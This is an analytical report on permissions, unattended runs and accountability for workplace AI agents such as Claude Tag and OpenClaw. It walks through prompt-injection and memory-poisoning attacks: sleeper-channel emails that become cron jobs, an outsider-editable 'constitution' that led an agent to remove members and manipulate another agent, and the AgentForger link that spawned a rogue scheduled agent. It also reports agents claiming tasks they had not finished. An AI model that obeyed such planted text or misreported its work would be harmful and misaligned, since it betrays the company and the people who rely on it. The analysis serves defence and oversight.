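The disagreement is about what counts as permission. Anthropic holds that an administrator authorised the channel's members by attaching the bundle to the channel. That's a fair description of a private channel whose members the administrator has checked. It's much less convincing for a public channel, because Anthropic says that in most workspaces anyone can join one and get whatever its bundles grant. The employee may not realise that joining gives them this access, and the administrator may not know they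 have joined.

Inviting someone to a channel lets them use A through the agent, even though A and their own rights stay the same. Tenable says the invitation gives them no new permissions, which is true in a narrow sense. But it seems to recognize the added access in practice, because it advises companies to review channel members and bundles together and to require approval for invitations to sensitive channels.

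The people admitted may work for another company, because Slack Connect lets two companies share a channel. Claude doesn't answer in these channels by default, but an administrator can turn it on. If a bundle is attached directly to the channel, Claude can then use the bundle's connectors for the other company's people as well. Anthropic warns administrators to check for such bundles before sharing a channel. The setting that limits Claude to the company's own members also applies in shared channels.

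Tenable reported its concerns to Anthropic on 30 June 2026, a week after the launch. Anthropic explained the access model the same day and later passed Tenable's comments about the setup process to its product team. Neither company treated the behaviour as a bug. Tenable compares the design to deployment bots and other automations, which also use a shared login. The comparison only partly supports Anthropic's design, because a deployment bot usually performs a few fixed actions, whereas people can ask Claude to do anything its account allows.

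### Private channels in Slack

Claude Tag is stricter with messages in private Slack channels. Pluto Security had a user ask it to summarise a private channel that Claude belonged to but the user did not. Claude reported that it couldn't find the channel, so it didn't use its own membership to give the user access.

In the next test, a member of the private channel asked about it from outside the channel. Claude refused this person too, whether they tried the channel's history, a search or Claude's memory, and even when they supplied the channel's internal ID. When the member asked inside the private channel, Claude read the channel normally.

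This rule is tighter than A ∩ R. Both Claude and the member were allowed to read the channel, so a requester-aware system would have permitted the request from anywhere. Claude Tag also considers where it will post the answer, which protects the other people there. Similarly, it doesn't search the workspace in channels with guests, because the results might include messages that the guests can't see.

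These tests by Pluto Security show that the objection is mainly about connected services, though they covered only one workspace and don't prove that the boundary always holds. Claude wouldn't read a private Slack channel for someone outside it. But if the company copied the channel's discussion into a wiki that Claude's account could open, any member of a channel with the wiki connector could ask Claude for it.

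### The planned check on the person asking

Anthropic said in June that it planned two additions. One would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. The other, an "identity-aware overlay", would let Claude act only when both the channel's settings and the requesting user's permissions allow it. The overlay corresponds to A ∩ R and would stop Priya from reading the source code through Claude.

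Tenable describes the additions as optional. A company could keep the shared identity, add the user-level check, or rely on the user's identity alone in a particular channel. Anthropic's *Release notes* list no user-level check for Claude Tag up to 12 November 2026. An entry for 5 November mentions "additional access controls" for Enterprise customers but does not describe them.

CNOE's *Roles vs Scopes* describes an open-source agent platform with a Slack bot that implements a version of this. Each request names the team it is for, and the platform checks its own records to confirm that the user belongs to that team and that the team may use the tool, so changing the team name in a request isn't enough to gain access. The records cover teams and tools, though, so the check doesn't necessarily reflect which individual files a person may open. For that, the platform would have to match each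 Slack user to an account in every connected service and look up that account's permissions.

Anthropic's planned check would also need a rule for Priya's nightly summary, because the check's description refers to the permissions of the "requesting user" and the summary runs without one.

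## Runs that start without anyone asking

Priya wanted the nightly summary and chose when it would run, and her colleagues would say she was responsible for it. Other runs are less closely tied to a person's request. The table lists six kinds, starting with the most closely tied.

| What starts the run | Who could count as the caller | When that link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled job | Whoever set it up | They leave, or nobody remembers why the job exists |
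| A change in something the agent is watching | Whoever set up the watch | Somebody else's message decides when the agent acts and what it reads |
| A periodic check-in | The owner, who left the feature on | The agent acts on something the owner never put on its checklist |
| An unprompted reply | The people whose messages the agent answers | They weren't asking for anything |
| A task the agent scheduled for itself | Whoever gave it the original work | The agent adds a task that the work didn't call for |
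| A step towards a standing goal | Whoever set the goal | That person didn't foresee the step and might have refused it |

### Scheduled jobs and watches

In July 2026, Pluto Security tested how easily a routine can be created in Claude Tag. A channel member set up a daily job with one sentence, without a confirmation step or a second person's approval. Claude announced the job and said that anyone in the channel could change or pause it.

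Documentation that Anthropic published in November still describes setting up a routine with a single message and mentions no approval step, though it lists a limit of one run an hour for each job.

Pluto Security also reported that routines continue after their creator leaves the organisation. Anthropic's *Set up routines*, from July, said the same, except that a routine stopped if someone removed its creator from the channel. The November documentation drops this exception. A routine now continues even if its creator leaves the channel or the company deactivates their Slack account. However, routines that someone sets up in a one-to-one direct message belong to that person's account and stop when the company removes the person from its Claude organisation.

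If Priya leaves the company, the nightly summary keeps running. The support team probably wants that, but the summary effectively no longer has a caller. Claude notifies a routine's creator when a job finishes or fails, and once Priya has left, those notices presumably reach nobody. Her colleagues can still list the channel's routines and stop this one. In July they could also rewrite it, but now they have to stop it and set up a replacement, so at least each version of the instructions has one author.

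When someone sets a watch, they choose what the agent looks out for, but other people's actions can determine when it runs. If Omar asks Claude to follow a pull request, Claude wakes when someone comments, an automated check fails, or someone merges the change. If the repository is public, a stranger's comment could presumably start a run. Omar is still the caller if Claude only tells him about the comment, because he asked for that, but if Claude does something the comment suggests, it's much harder to say that Omar asked for it.

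Claude Tag can follow only individual pull requests. People can't set up a routine from Slack that starts on every new one, which limits how many strangers can trigger it. Claude Code allows broader triggers. In one of Anthropic's examples, whenever someone merges a change to one software library, a routine makes the same change in a second library and opens a pull request there. The person who merged the first change may not know that the second library exists.

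### Heartbeats

OpenClaw calls its periodic check-in a heartbeat, and the agent's checklist is a file called HEARTBEAT.md. Shapira and colleagues described a 30-minute default in February 2026, and OpenClaw's documentation still listed it in July. At that default, the agent runs 48 times a day. Setting the interval to zero turns heartbeats off.

An owner usually learns about a heartbeat only if the agent decides to raise an alert. When nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a fixed phrase, and OpenClaw discards the reply, including up to 300 characters of other text that the agent writes alongside the phrase. The chat window also hides the heartbeat's prompt and tool calls by default, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

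The model may get little indication that nobody is there, because it processes a heartbeat much like an ordinary message from the user. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) explains that NanoClaw, a related program, puts scheduled tasks in the same queue as ordinary messages.

The owner can reasonably count as the caller for items they put on the checklist. But the agent can edit the checklist too, and an item such as "check the inbox" brings in whatever strangers have sent. In the 24 January 2026 version, which Zhang and colleagues tested, heartbeats ran in the same session as the owner's conversation, so anything the agent read in the background could still be in its context when the owner next wrote to it.

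One example is an email, apparently from a colleague, that recommends a particular version of some software. The agent reads it during a heartbeat, but the owner never sees it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to install the software, and the agent chooses the recommended version because the advice is now in its memory.

To measure this, the researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted false claims about software security, finance and academic references. OpenClaw agents came across these claims during heartbeats and were misled in up to 61% of cases within the same session. The effect was strongest when other accounts seemed to agree. When the agents saved their notes as usual, up to 91% of the false claims entered long-term memory, and up to 76% influenced answers in a later session. In a more realistic test that mixed the false posts with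 ordinary ones, some of the effect still carried over between sessions.

None of this needed prompt injection, because the posts contained false information and no instructions.

OpenClaw has changed since January. In February someone proposed a fix to remove uneventful heartbeats from the session's transcript. *HEARTBEAT.md Example*, a community guide, shows a setting that gives heartbeats their own session. A separate session should keep a false post out of the owner's conversation, but it would help much less if the agent saved the post's claim to long-term memory, because later sessions read that memory too.

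### Replies that nobody asked for

Claude Tag can also start work in response to an ordinary conversation between colleagues. Until August 2026, a small classifier decided whether Claude should respond to each new message based on that message alone. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes the replacement, in which Claude considers its memory, its standing instructions and the rest of the channel. It can then answer, begin longer work in a thread, add the message to work already under way, or stay silent.

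In Anthropic's example, two engineers are working on the same bug. One posts a theory and the other posts evidence for it, but neither has time to investigate or asks anyone else to. The old classifier would have ignored both messages, but Claude now reads them together, opens a thread and starts investigating.

It's hard to name a caller for this run because neither message would have started it alone, and only Claude connected them. Both engineers would probably have said yes if Claude had offered, but that's a guess about what they wanted, and Claude both made that guess and acted on it.

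Anthropic says the change made Claude roughly 30% better at deciding when to respond. It gives no error rates, so the figure doesn't show how often Claude still starts work that nobody wants.

Any channel member can switch automatic replies off. In July, according to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, members had to save an instruction in the channel's memory and rely on the model to follow it. A switch is presumably more dependable, if the software enforces it rather than the model.

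Pluto Security found that Claude ignores messages that other programs post to Slack under a bot identity, so software can't easily start a run this way. Anthropic also says that messages from employees who aren't allowed to use Claude never trigger an automatic reply. That rule was simple when one message led to one reply. It's less clear how it applies when a reply follows from several messages, such as evidence posted by a barred employee and a theory posted by a permitted colleague.

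### Tasks the agent sets itself

An agent can also create its own later runs. Shapira and colleagues give the example of an OpenClaw agent told to set up an email account, which could write the necessary steps into HEARTBEAT.md, work on them at each heartbeat, and add new tasks when it meets an obstacle. It could do the same with a *cron job*, a task that runs at a set time. The owner clearly asked for the first step, but by the tenth the agent may be working on a task it added because of something it read along the way.

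A standing goal has no last step. Suppose Helen tells the company's agent to keep the number of unanswered support emails below 20. One night there are 35. The agent could get below 20 by writing 16 hurried replies, or by marking the oldest emails as resolved without answering them. Helen specified only the number, but she would surely object to the second method.

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) inspected the code of twelve open-source AI companions and assistants, without running it, and found the same division of labour. Typically, code starts the model on a timer, and the model's output determines what happens in the run. A person has therefore arranged for the run to take place without anyone deciding what it will do.

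Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. They understood the timers because they had set them up themselves, but they still saw what the agent did after waking as its own choice. This suggests that owners may stop thinking of such runs as theirs, though the builders' impression doesn't make the agent responsible for the result.

Agents can use heartbeats and cron jobs to pursue a goal without being prompted, but those in *Agents of Chaos* very seldom did, which surprised Shapira and colleagues. The agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. Ash did so even though its owner had told it to act autonomously. Faulty software was part of the reason, since scheduled tasks often failed to start. But after upgrading OpenClaw on 10 February, the team still didn't see agents organise their own work with heartbeats or cron jobs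 unless a person had explicitly told them to.

This is good evidence that having a scheduler didn't make those agents self-directed. It's weaker evidence about newer products, because the study covered two models from early 2026 and Anthropic has since redesigned Claude Tag to start work unprompted.

### An email that becomes a scheduled job

An outsider can use these runs even if the agent never sets itself a task. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (May 2026), Maloyan and Namiot describe how text can enter an agent in one place, remain in its memory, files or schedule, and take effect later somewhere else. They call this a *sleeper channel*. The outsider does nothing between the text's arrival and its effect.

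Their main scenario involves an OpenClaw agent that reads email. Unlike Claude Tag, OpenClaw lets only the owner create scheduled jobs, so the outsider has to get the owner to do it:

1. The outsider sends an email that recommends a daily "health check". The email includes a web address, which belongs to the outsider.
2. The agent summarises the email in a memory note and keeps the address.
3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email.
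4. The agent finds the note and creates a cron job that reports to the outsider's address. OpenClaw accepts the job because the owner asked for it.
5. The timer fires each day, and the job contacts that address.

The owner asked for a health check, so the request rightly passes a check on the caller. The owner can see that the agent is creating a cron job, but can't tell that the address in it came from a stranger. In Hardy's story, the same user named the billing file and ran the compiler. Here, the outsider supplied the address days in advance, and the owner gives the command that uses it.

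This analysis covers OpenClaw's source code as of 27 April 2026 and does not include a success rate measured on a running system. The owner must also have turned on the scheduler and outbound network access, which are not part of the paper's baseline setup.

Maloyan and Namiot tested one step with a model alone. They gave an unnamed model OpenClaw's warning about untrusted content, a memory note containing the outsider's address, and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid job containing that address. A two-stage version had the same outcome in 7 of 10 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. The results suggest that the warning isn't enough. They are much weaker evidence of how often the whole sequence would work, since a real agent would have to find the right note among many others, and an owner would first have to want the health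 check.

### Where the outsider's text waits

Maloyan and Namiot classify sleeper channels along two axes. The first is where the text is stored: in the current conversation, long-term memory, a skill (a reusable set of instructions) that the agent has written for itself, a file, or a timer. The second is how far the effect is from the point of entry. It may occur in the same session, in a later one, through another channel, in a message to the owner's contacts, or outside the agent's own process.

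The health check belongs under "timer" and "outside the agent's own process", although the text was stored in memory for several days first. The paper describes three other combinations in less detail.

| Where the text arrives | What remains | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| An email | A memory note, then a scheduled job | The owner asks for the job, and the timer then runs it |
| An email | A memory note | The owner asks about a related topic, and the agent sends an email |
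| A group chat | A skill in a shared workspace | The owner's main session loads the skill |
| A web page with setup advice | A line in the settings of the owner's terminal | The owner opens a terminal |

In the last case, the owner's computer runs the line without the agent, so the line would still run the next time the owner opened a terminal, even if they had switched the agent off. The group-chat case requires a less restrictive workspace setting than OpenClaw's default.

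The paper also groups cases by what makes the agent use the stored text again: a request from the owner, the agent's own activity, or an outside event such as a timer. It classifies the health check as owner-triggered because the owner's request makes the agent retrieve the note. That is right for the first run, but the timer alone starts every later run.

Pluto Security saw something similar in Claude Tag's memory. One user had Claude save a harmless invented fact in a public channel. Claude later repeated it to a different user in another public channel, and another time brought it up when asked an open-ended question that didn't mention it. A false statement about how the company works could presumably spread the same way, long after whoever planted it had stopped writing.

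Claude Tag did much better when the stored text was meant to become a routine. Pluto Security put an instruction to create a daily routine inside a support ticket, then asked Claude to summarise the ticket. Claude summarised the reported bug but refused to create the routine, saying the instruction "didn't come from you". The researchers also tried a channel instruction telling Claude to treat any directions in pasted tickets as already authorised. Claude still refused to follow a ticket's directions and flagged them as an injection.

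These refusals are encouraging, and they show the model applying the right test to a crude attack. In the health-check scenario, though, the owner asks for the job directly, so an agent could refuse every routine requested in a ticket or email and still create this one.

### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

In case 10 of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who wasn't the owner persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" with him, a set of rules for running the Discord server. They kept it in a GitHub Gist, a text file hosted on GitHub, and Ash saved a link to the file in its memory. The researcher could edit the file at any time, whereas the address in the health check stays the same once the agent has stored it.

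The researcher then added "holidays" to the constitution, each with its own rules of behaviour. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to try to make other agents shut down, so it sent the agent Flux a manipulative email. On another holiday, Ash was allowed to send professional emails without permission. The researcher also added a table of banned members. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server, including members of the research team.

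When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash also sent them the link and explained what the document was for, though nobody had told it to.

Anyone who reviewed Ash's memory when it saved the link would have found an ordinary set of server rules. The harmful parts were added later to the linked document and were never in the memory file. An owner who lets an agent follow a document outside the owner's control is in effect letting the document's editors direct the agent for as long as the link remains.

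The case is a weaker example of a run without a caller, because the researcher was still present when Ash acted. He reminded Ash to check which day it was and asked it to carry out the bans. Ash might have followed the rules without a reminder if it had consulted the constitution during a heartbeat, but the study didn't show this.

### A link that created an agent

Unlike Ash's constitution, which changed how an existing agent behaved, an attack on ChatGPT called AgentForger created a new agent with its own schedule. The security company Zenity Labs found and named the attack, which The Decoder describes in *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*.

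OpenAI's Workspace Agents let employees build agents that use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive. Normally an employee writes the instructions, connects the services, tests the agent and publishes it. Zenity found that a link to the builder page could contain the instructions, and that the page ran them as soon as it opened. If an employee was logged in and had already connected at least one service, clicking the link was enough to start the run.

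The link in Zenity's demonstration contained instructions for the builder to connect the services the employee had already authorised and to set every permission for reading, writing and deleting to "Never ask". The builder then published the agent and started it in preview mode, which used the employee's real accounts. No approval request appeared, because the builder had turned off approvals before the first run.

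The agent also received twelve hourly schedules, staggered so that it ran every five minutes, or 288 times a day. On each run, it searched Outlook for emails from the attacker with "TASK" in the subject line, followed their instructions and sent back the results. An hourly limit on each job, like the one in Claude Tag, doesn't by itself prevent someone from staggering schedules this way.

In the tests, Zenity used these emails to have the agent map the organisation, find a database password in Slack, and send colleagues a link to a fake login page from the employee's Teams account. The attacker could decide on each of these steps after sending the original link. In the health-check scenario, the outsider has to put everything in one email and hope that the owner acts on it.

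The employee counted as the caller only because she had clicked a link. Zenity says the platform treated the agent as one she had created, approved, scheduled and launched herself. After that click, the timer and the attacker's emails could trigger the agent without any action from her.

Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. The fix blocked new attacks by this route but wouldn't necessarily remove an agent that someone had already created through it, so a company that suspected an attack would still have had to check its employees' agents and schedules for ones they didn't recognise.

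## Finding out afterwards who caused an action

A company that finds a scheduled job or a finished change it doesn't recognise will want to know who was behind it. If an agent with connectors made the change, an investigator may want to know which account acted, which run the action belonged to, what started that run, whose text shaped it, and which person or organisation should answer for the result. Each question may have a different answer. For example, a service account may have acted during a run in a Slack thread, a timer may have started the run, and a stranger may have written the text that shaped it, while responsibility for the result remains unsettled.

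### The same pull request twice

Suppose a pull request changes the support phone number on the invented company's help page. A programmer merges it, and customers who call the new number reach a stranger. The company uses Claude Tag as its agent, on the Enterprise plan.

The pull request would look the same in either of two cases. In the first, Omar asked Claude in Slack to update the number and swapped two digits when typing it. In the second, Priya had told her nightly job to correct mistakes that customers point out in the help pages, and an email from an unknown address supplied the number.

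| Question | Omar's request | Priya's nightly job |
|---|---|---|
| Which account opened the pull request? | The Claude GitHub App, according to GitHub | The Claude GitHub App, according to GitHub |
| Which run did it belong to? | The one in the Slack thread that the pull request links to | The one in the Slack thread that the pull request links to |
| What started the run? | Omar's message in the thread | A timer, in a job whose details name Priya as creator |
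| Whose text shaped it? | Omar's, since the transcript has the number in his message | A stranger's, since the transcript has the number in an email |
| Who is responsible? | No record answers this | No record answers this |

The link from the pull request to the Slack thread saves the investigator a lot of work. Anthropic describes such links for code changes, but in most other connected services the only record is the service account's name in the log. If Claude had changed the number in a customer database instead, the investigator would probably have had to compare the time of the change with the times of the agent's runs.

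Enterprise customers can also list the agent's sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API, which is for people who review a company's records. A session is the stored record of the work in one thread, channel or direct message. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the field for a session's owning user is empty when the session belongs to the agent. Another field names the person who started the run, but only if Claude Tag recorded one. The field for who sent each message can also be empty.

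For Omar's request, the Slack thread fills any such gap. Priya's job takes longer to trace because no field gives a scheduled task's name or timetable. The investigator has to compare the session's time and contents with the administrators' list of scheduled jobs.

The API's user filter matches sessions by their owner, not by the person who started them. Someone who searches for Omar's ID will therefore miss every agent-owned session that he started in a channel, and could wrongly conclude that he never used the agent.

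### What Claude Tag's records hold

In June, Anthropic said that Claude Tag records every routine, memory write and network call made with the agent's credentials. Pluto Security checked part of this in July by having Claude take actions and then looking for them in the network export, an hourly file that administrators could download.

When the researchers asked Claude to reach a website that no administrator had allowed, the request was blocked, and the export contained exactly one matching event, with the Slack user, the channel, the thread and the reason for the refusal. For a request like that, an investigator can trace the network event to a person without guessing.

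The researchers then had Claude create a GitHub issue. The export contained nothing about the issue for that hour or the hours around it. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done*, from the same month, explains that the export left out Git traffic and anything that went through an MCP connector, which includes code changes and many of the agent's other tool calls. A routine that the researchers had set up also left no entry, because it posted its results through MCP. The export format has a field for a routine's ID, so Anthropic evidently meant to cover scheduled runs.

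Anthropic's June statement may still be true of the records it keeps for itself. That doesn't help a customer who can't read them.

Pluto Security also reported that the list of scheduled work showed a routine's timetable and prompt but not its creator. Anthropic's documentation from mid-July already mentioned a "Created by" entry in each routine's details, so the researchers may have missed it or tested an earlier version. The entry was still there in December.

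It's less clear whether the export has improved. By December, Anthropic was calling it "best effort" and warning that Claude may have made a request even if the export has no entry for it. Anthropic tells investigators to check the connected service's own log as well. GitHub requests still go through a separate proxy from the one the export covered in July, so they are probably still missing.

Access to transcripts has improved more clearly. In August, according to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, customers couldn't list Claude Tag sessions through the Compliance API. By November, Enterprise customers with the API enabled could get the sessions and their transcripts. A transcript includes tool calls and their results, so the GitHub issue that was missing from the export should appear there. Companies on the Team plan don't get this access and have to rely on Slack threads, the administrators'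 activity page and the logs of connected services. Neither plan has a log that lists every action and who asked for it.

An investigator can also destroy evidence by deleting things too soon. Anthropic says that deleting a routine also deletes the sessions it ran. Pausing the routine keeps them. Deleting a Slack channel erases that channel's transcripts too, and because the deletion starts in Slack, the company's Claude audit log does not record it. A company should therefore pause a harmful routine and export the transcripts before it deletes anything.

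Transcripts are more reliable when someone tries to rewrite a conversation. If someone edits a Slack message that Claude has already read, the transcript keeps both versions, and deleting a reply doesn't remove it from the transcript. An employee can't hide a bad instruction by editing it later, although anyone who checks only Slack will see a harmless version.

### Which text moved the model

A transcript contains what the model read, which narrows down who could have caused the action. On a busy night, Priya's job might read 60 emails. By default, the Compliance API returns only the first 10,000 bytes of each text entry in a tool's result, which is less than 2,000 words of English. If the email tool returns everything as one entry, the email with the phone number could easily fall in the part the API cuts off. The investigator can raise the limit to about a megabyte, but has to know to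 do this. Transcripts also omit images, so they wouldn't show an instruction inside a picture.

A phone number is easy to trace because it probably appears in only one email. Tracing is much harder when the outsider's text influences a judgement. Suppose several customers complain that the returns policy is unfair, and the agent rewrites the page in softer language. The transcript would include all the complaints but wouldn't show which of them, if any, led to the rewrite. It also omits the model's reasoning.

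Asking the agent isn't a reliable alternative. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents often reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. One agent, Ash, said it had deleted a secret by resetting an email account, but the data was still recoverable. In another case, an agent read its own earlier messages in a shared Discord channel, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code to compare the two. An agent that can mistake its own messages for someone else's may also misreport whose message it followed.

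A better test would be to rerun the job several times with the suspicious email and several times without it. If Claude proposes the wrong number in nine of ten runs with the email and none of ten without it, the email almost certainly caused the change. The company would need the same model version, instructions and inbox, and a copy of the repository where the repeated runs can do no harm. Even then, the result would show only that the email mattered, not whether its author was a fraudster or a customer who remembered the number wrongly.

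The test gets more complicated if the agent read the email a week earlier and saved the number in its memory. That night's transcript would then contain the memory note but not the email, and removing the email from the inbox would change nothing. The investigator would have to search older transcripts for the run that wrote the note.

### Naming both the person and the agent

When the agent uses a service account, the connected service's log identifies the agent but not the person who asked. Anthropic says that work done through a member's personal connector is recorded under that member's name, so the service's log might make it look as though Omar had done the work himself.

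*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls this kind of record a "black hole for accountability and forensics". The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to online services. It argues that agents should act with delegated authority instead of impersonating users. An agent would then have to prove that it is acting for Omar while remaining identifiable as separate from him.

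OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to their account without sharing a password, has had a way to do this since 2020. It's called token exchange, and its specification is RFC 8693. The agent's software sends an authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for, and an actor token, which identifies the agent. The server checks them and issues a new token for the service the agent wants to use. In simplified form, the new token could contain:

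```
subject: omar
actor:   company-agent
```

The service can then record both names. If the agent passes the work to a second agent through another exchange, the new token can list the second agent as the current actor and keep the first one inside that entry. Services use only the subject and the current actor to decide on access, but the earlier actors are still useful to an investigator.

The actor token is optional, though. Without it, the exchange can produce a token that names only Omar, so the log is no more informative than before.

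The names can also get lost on the way to the service. South notes that MCP doesn't yet fully standardise how a connector's server logs in to the service behind it, such as GitHub or Salesforce, so developers often build their own solutions. A server might receive a token that names Omar and the agent, then contact GitHub with its own key. GitHub's log would then contain only the key owner's name, although the server's log could contain both Omar's and the agent's. One remedy is a gateway that checks every request and logs both names before passing it on. This works even with older services that accept only a simple key, as long as the agent can't bypass the gateway.

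Agents can influence each other without exchanging tokens. When Ash sent Flux a manipulative email, Flux received only text. A chain of actors records which agent handed authority to which, so it would have had no entry for that email.

Shared agents also make it harder to find out who caused an action. OAuth was designed for one person authorising one application, and South says no popular protocol supports agents that work for a group. Separate tokens for Jordan's and Sam's requests wouldn't solve this, because the token for an action based on their combined answer could still name only one subject.

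### A run with no subject

Priya's nightly job has a more basic problem, because token exchange requires a subject token, but when the job runs at midnight, Priya hasn't asked for anything since she set it up. Somebody has to decide in advance whom that token will identify.

The company could store Priya's permission and name her as the subject every night. An investigator would then have a person to talk to, but could also be misled, because the log for the phone number would look just like the log for a change that Priya had personally requested. If the field were empty, the investigator could at least see that something was missing.

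The company could instead let the agent act only under its own identity. South expects this to be the most common arrangement in companies in the near term. The agent would have a service account with extra details attached, such as its model, provider and version. The version would help anyone who wanted to repeat the run, but the record still wouldn't name a person. Claude Tag's identity token doesn't name one either.

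The agent can also find a real subject during the run. Under the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication standard, it can send a request to Priya's phone and continue other work until she answers. Her decision becomes part of the audit trail. If she approves the new phone number, she has authorised that particular change, although she may have had no better way than the agent to tell that the number was wrong.

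None of these tokens has a field for the customer who supplied the number, because a token records who delegated authority and the customer delegated nothing. Likewise, when Omar makes a request and the agent follows an instruction hidden in a file it opens for him, the token doesn't identify the file's author. To do that, the company needs a separate record of where each piece of text came from.

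Other proposals concern who is accountable for an agent in general. Many companies use a standard called SCIM to create and remove employees' accounts automatically. South describes a draft extension that would give each agent an entry with attributes, group memberships and owners. An investigator could then look up whose agent acted, even when a run had no caller. When the owner leaves, the company could transfer the agent to someone else or shut it down in the same process that removes the owner's account.

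In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, with agent identity, authorisation and security among its priorities. Shapira and colleagues say these standards need to prevent the failures they observed, such as agents obeying strangers and falling for impersonation. They leave open whether current agents can support such standards. The agent Ash, for example, trusted a display name even though it could read user IDs.

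### When the investigator is on the outside

The invented company can at least read its own agent's transcripts. An organisation that finds somebody else's agent in its systems has only its own logs, which may contain little more than network addresses, account names and times. One common arrangement that makes tracing harder is dynamic client registration, which South criticises. MCP has used this method to let any program register with a server and obtain credentials automatically. If registration is open to the public, the server can end up with many clients that have no link to a real developer or company.

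Two incidents from 2026 show how long it can take to trace an intrusion to the agents behind it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed on 16 July that attackers had broken in between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says it found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. In the other case, access to an Australian Medicare portal took place in June, and OpenAI learned about it in August.

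Both incidents are relevant here because an organisation affected by an agent's action can't normally see the agent's instructions or the run that the action belonged to. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI, which was running the agents, made the connection. If OpenAI hadn't looked, or hadn't disclosed what it found, Hugging Face might have waited much longer to learn who was responsible. Neither incident began with an outsider's message, so they aren't evidence of how often prompt injection succeeds.

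### Who should answer for the result

Records could show that the company's agent changed the phone number after reading a stranger's email, during a job that Priya set up, but they wouldn't settle who is responsible. Shapira and colleagues raise the same question about the case of the secret, in which Ash wiped out its owner's mail server at someone else's request. They ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't set up access controls, the developers whose framework gave the agent unrestricted command-line access, or the provider whose training left the model so easy to pressure. They note that psychology, philosophy and law approach blame differently, and they don't choose among the candidates. By "responsibility" they mean the accountability of people and institutions, which in practice rules out the agent.

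The argument for holding the owner responsible is that the owner decides what the agent can access and benefits from its work. The invented company let an unattended job propose changes to a public page based on what unknown customers said, and then merged the result. It could have limited the job to summaries. The customers who called the wrong number were dealing with the company, and they can't be expected to work out whether the model or its settings were at fault.

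But owners can control only what the provider lets them. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak, and a company that accepts Claude Tag's defaults may give the agent wider access than it realises. The provider can change the model's training and the default settings, and it can learn from failures across many customers. It may also hold the best evidence, as Anthropic does with Claude Tag's transcripts. Making providers responsible would put the cost on the party that can do most to reduce the risk.

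The argument is weaker when the provider has no say in how the agent is set up. With OpenClaw, the software and the model come from different parties, so there is no single provider to blame. In *Agents of Chaos*, the research team itself chose the agents' loose settings. A developer can make a model more resistant to manipulation, but can't check what every owner has connected to it.

Holding the requester responsible makes most sense when the person asked for the harmful action itself. If Omar typed the wrong digits, most people would treat his mistake as if he had edited the page by hand. The researcher who posed as Ash's owner and had it delete its own files was responsible in a stronger sense, because he knew he had no right to ask. Priya is much harder to blame, because she asked for useful corrections and never saw the number. The two engineers in Anthropic's example are harder still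 to blame, because their messages started an investigation that neither had requested.

The stranger who sent the phone number deserves most of the blame if they meant to deceive, but the company may have only a throwaway email address to trace them with. If the email was an honest mistake, the stranger was just reporting an error, as customers are supposed to do.

More than one party can be responsible. A company could owe its customers an apology and compensation and still have a fair complaint about the product it bought. Shapira and colleagues suggest that those who build and deploy agents should, at a minimum, state what human oversight exists, what it can realistically achieve and which failures it won't catch. If the company had written this down for Priya's job, it would at least have had to ask whether the programmer who merges a change is also supposed to check the facts in it.

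For runs without a caller, the case against the owner seems the strongest, since the owner's organisation decided that the agent should act at that hour with those permissions. That case is weaker when the provider's software decides when to start a run. With Claude Tag's unprompted replies, the owner may have only left a feature switched on, while Anthropic's model chose when to act.

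## Blocking a harmful action when there is nobody to refuse

The invented company wouldn't have to work out who should answer for the wrong phone number if something had blocked the change. But many of the usual ways to stop an AI system from doing harm depend on someone making a request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. Priya's nightly job runs with a valid credential but has no requester to verify.

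### Controls that need a caller

In a chat window, the person who asked for something harmful sees the refusal and has to give up or try again, and the provider can notice an account that keeps trying. In the nightly job, the model can refuse an instruction in an email, which protects the company that night. But Priya won't hear about it unless the job reports it. If the email is still in the inbox the next night, the model has to refuse the instruction again.

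Asking what a request is for doesn't help much either. Priya is asleep, and the only other person the agent could ask is the one who sent the new number, who would say the old number was wrong. Priya's stored instruction to correct mistakes that customers point out gives the agent no way to tell a false correction from a true one.

If the agent needs confirmation and nobody answers, the software can wait, drop the action or go ahead. Going ahead defeats the purpose of asking. Waiting and dropping the action are safe, but an owner who keeps finding unfinished jobs will be tempted to turn off the confirmation prompts.

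A provider can also limit or ban the account behind a harmful run. Suppose a stranger's email gets a company's support agent to send phishing messages. The provider sees the company's account sending them. Banning that account stops the messages, but the attacked company also loses its support agent. The stranger has no account to lose and can write to another company from the same address.

If a provider never banned hijacked accounts, dishonest customers could plant an instruction in their own inbox and blame a stranger. Suspending the run and its credentials while somebody reads the transcript seems fairer, since it stops the damage before anyone decides who is at fault.

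Providers can reserve sensitive capabilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, for customers whose identity they have verified. This keeps strangers from asking for those capabilities directly, but it doesn't protect a verified customer whose agent reads public issues on a timer. A stranger who takes over that run through an issue directs a less restricted model than they could have used themselves.

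### Giving every action a caller

One response is to require a caller for every action. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway, a separate server that checks an agent's tool calls before they take effect. It works in five steps:

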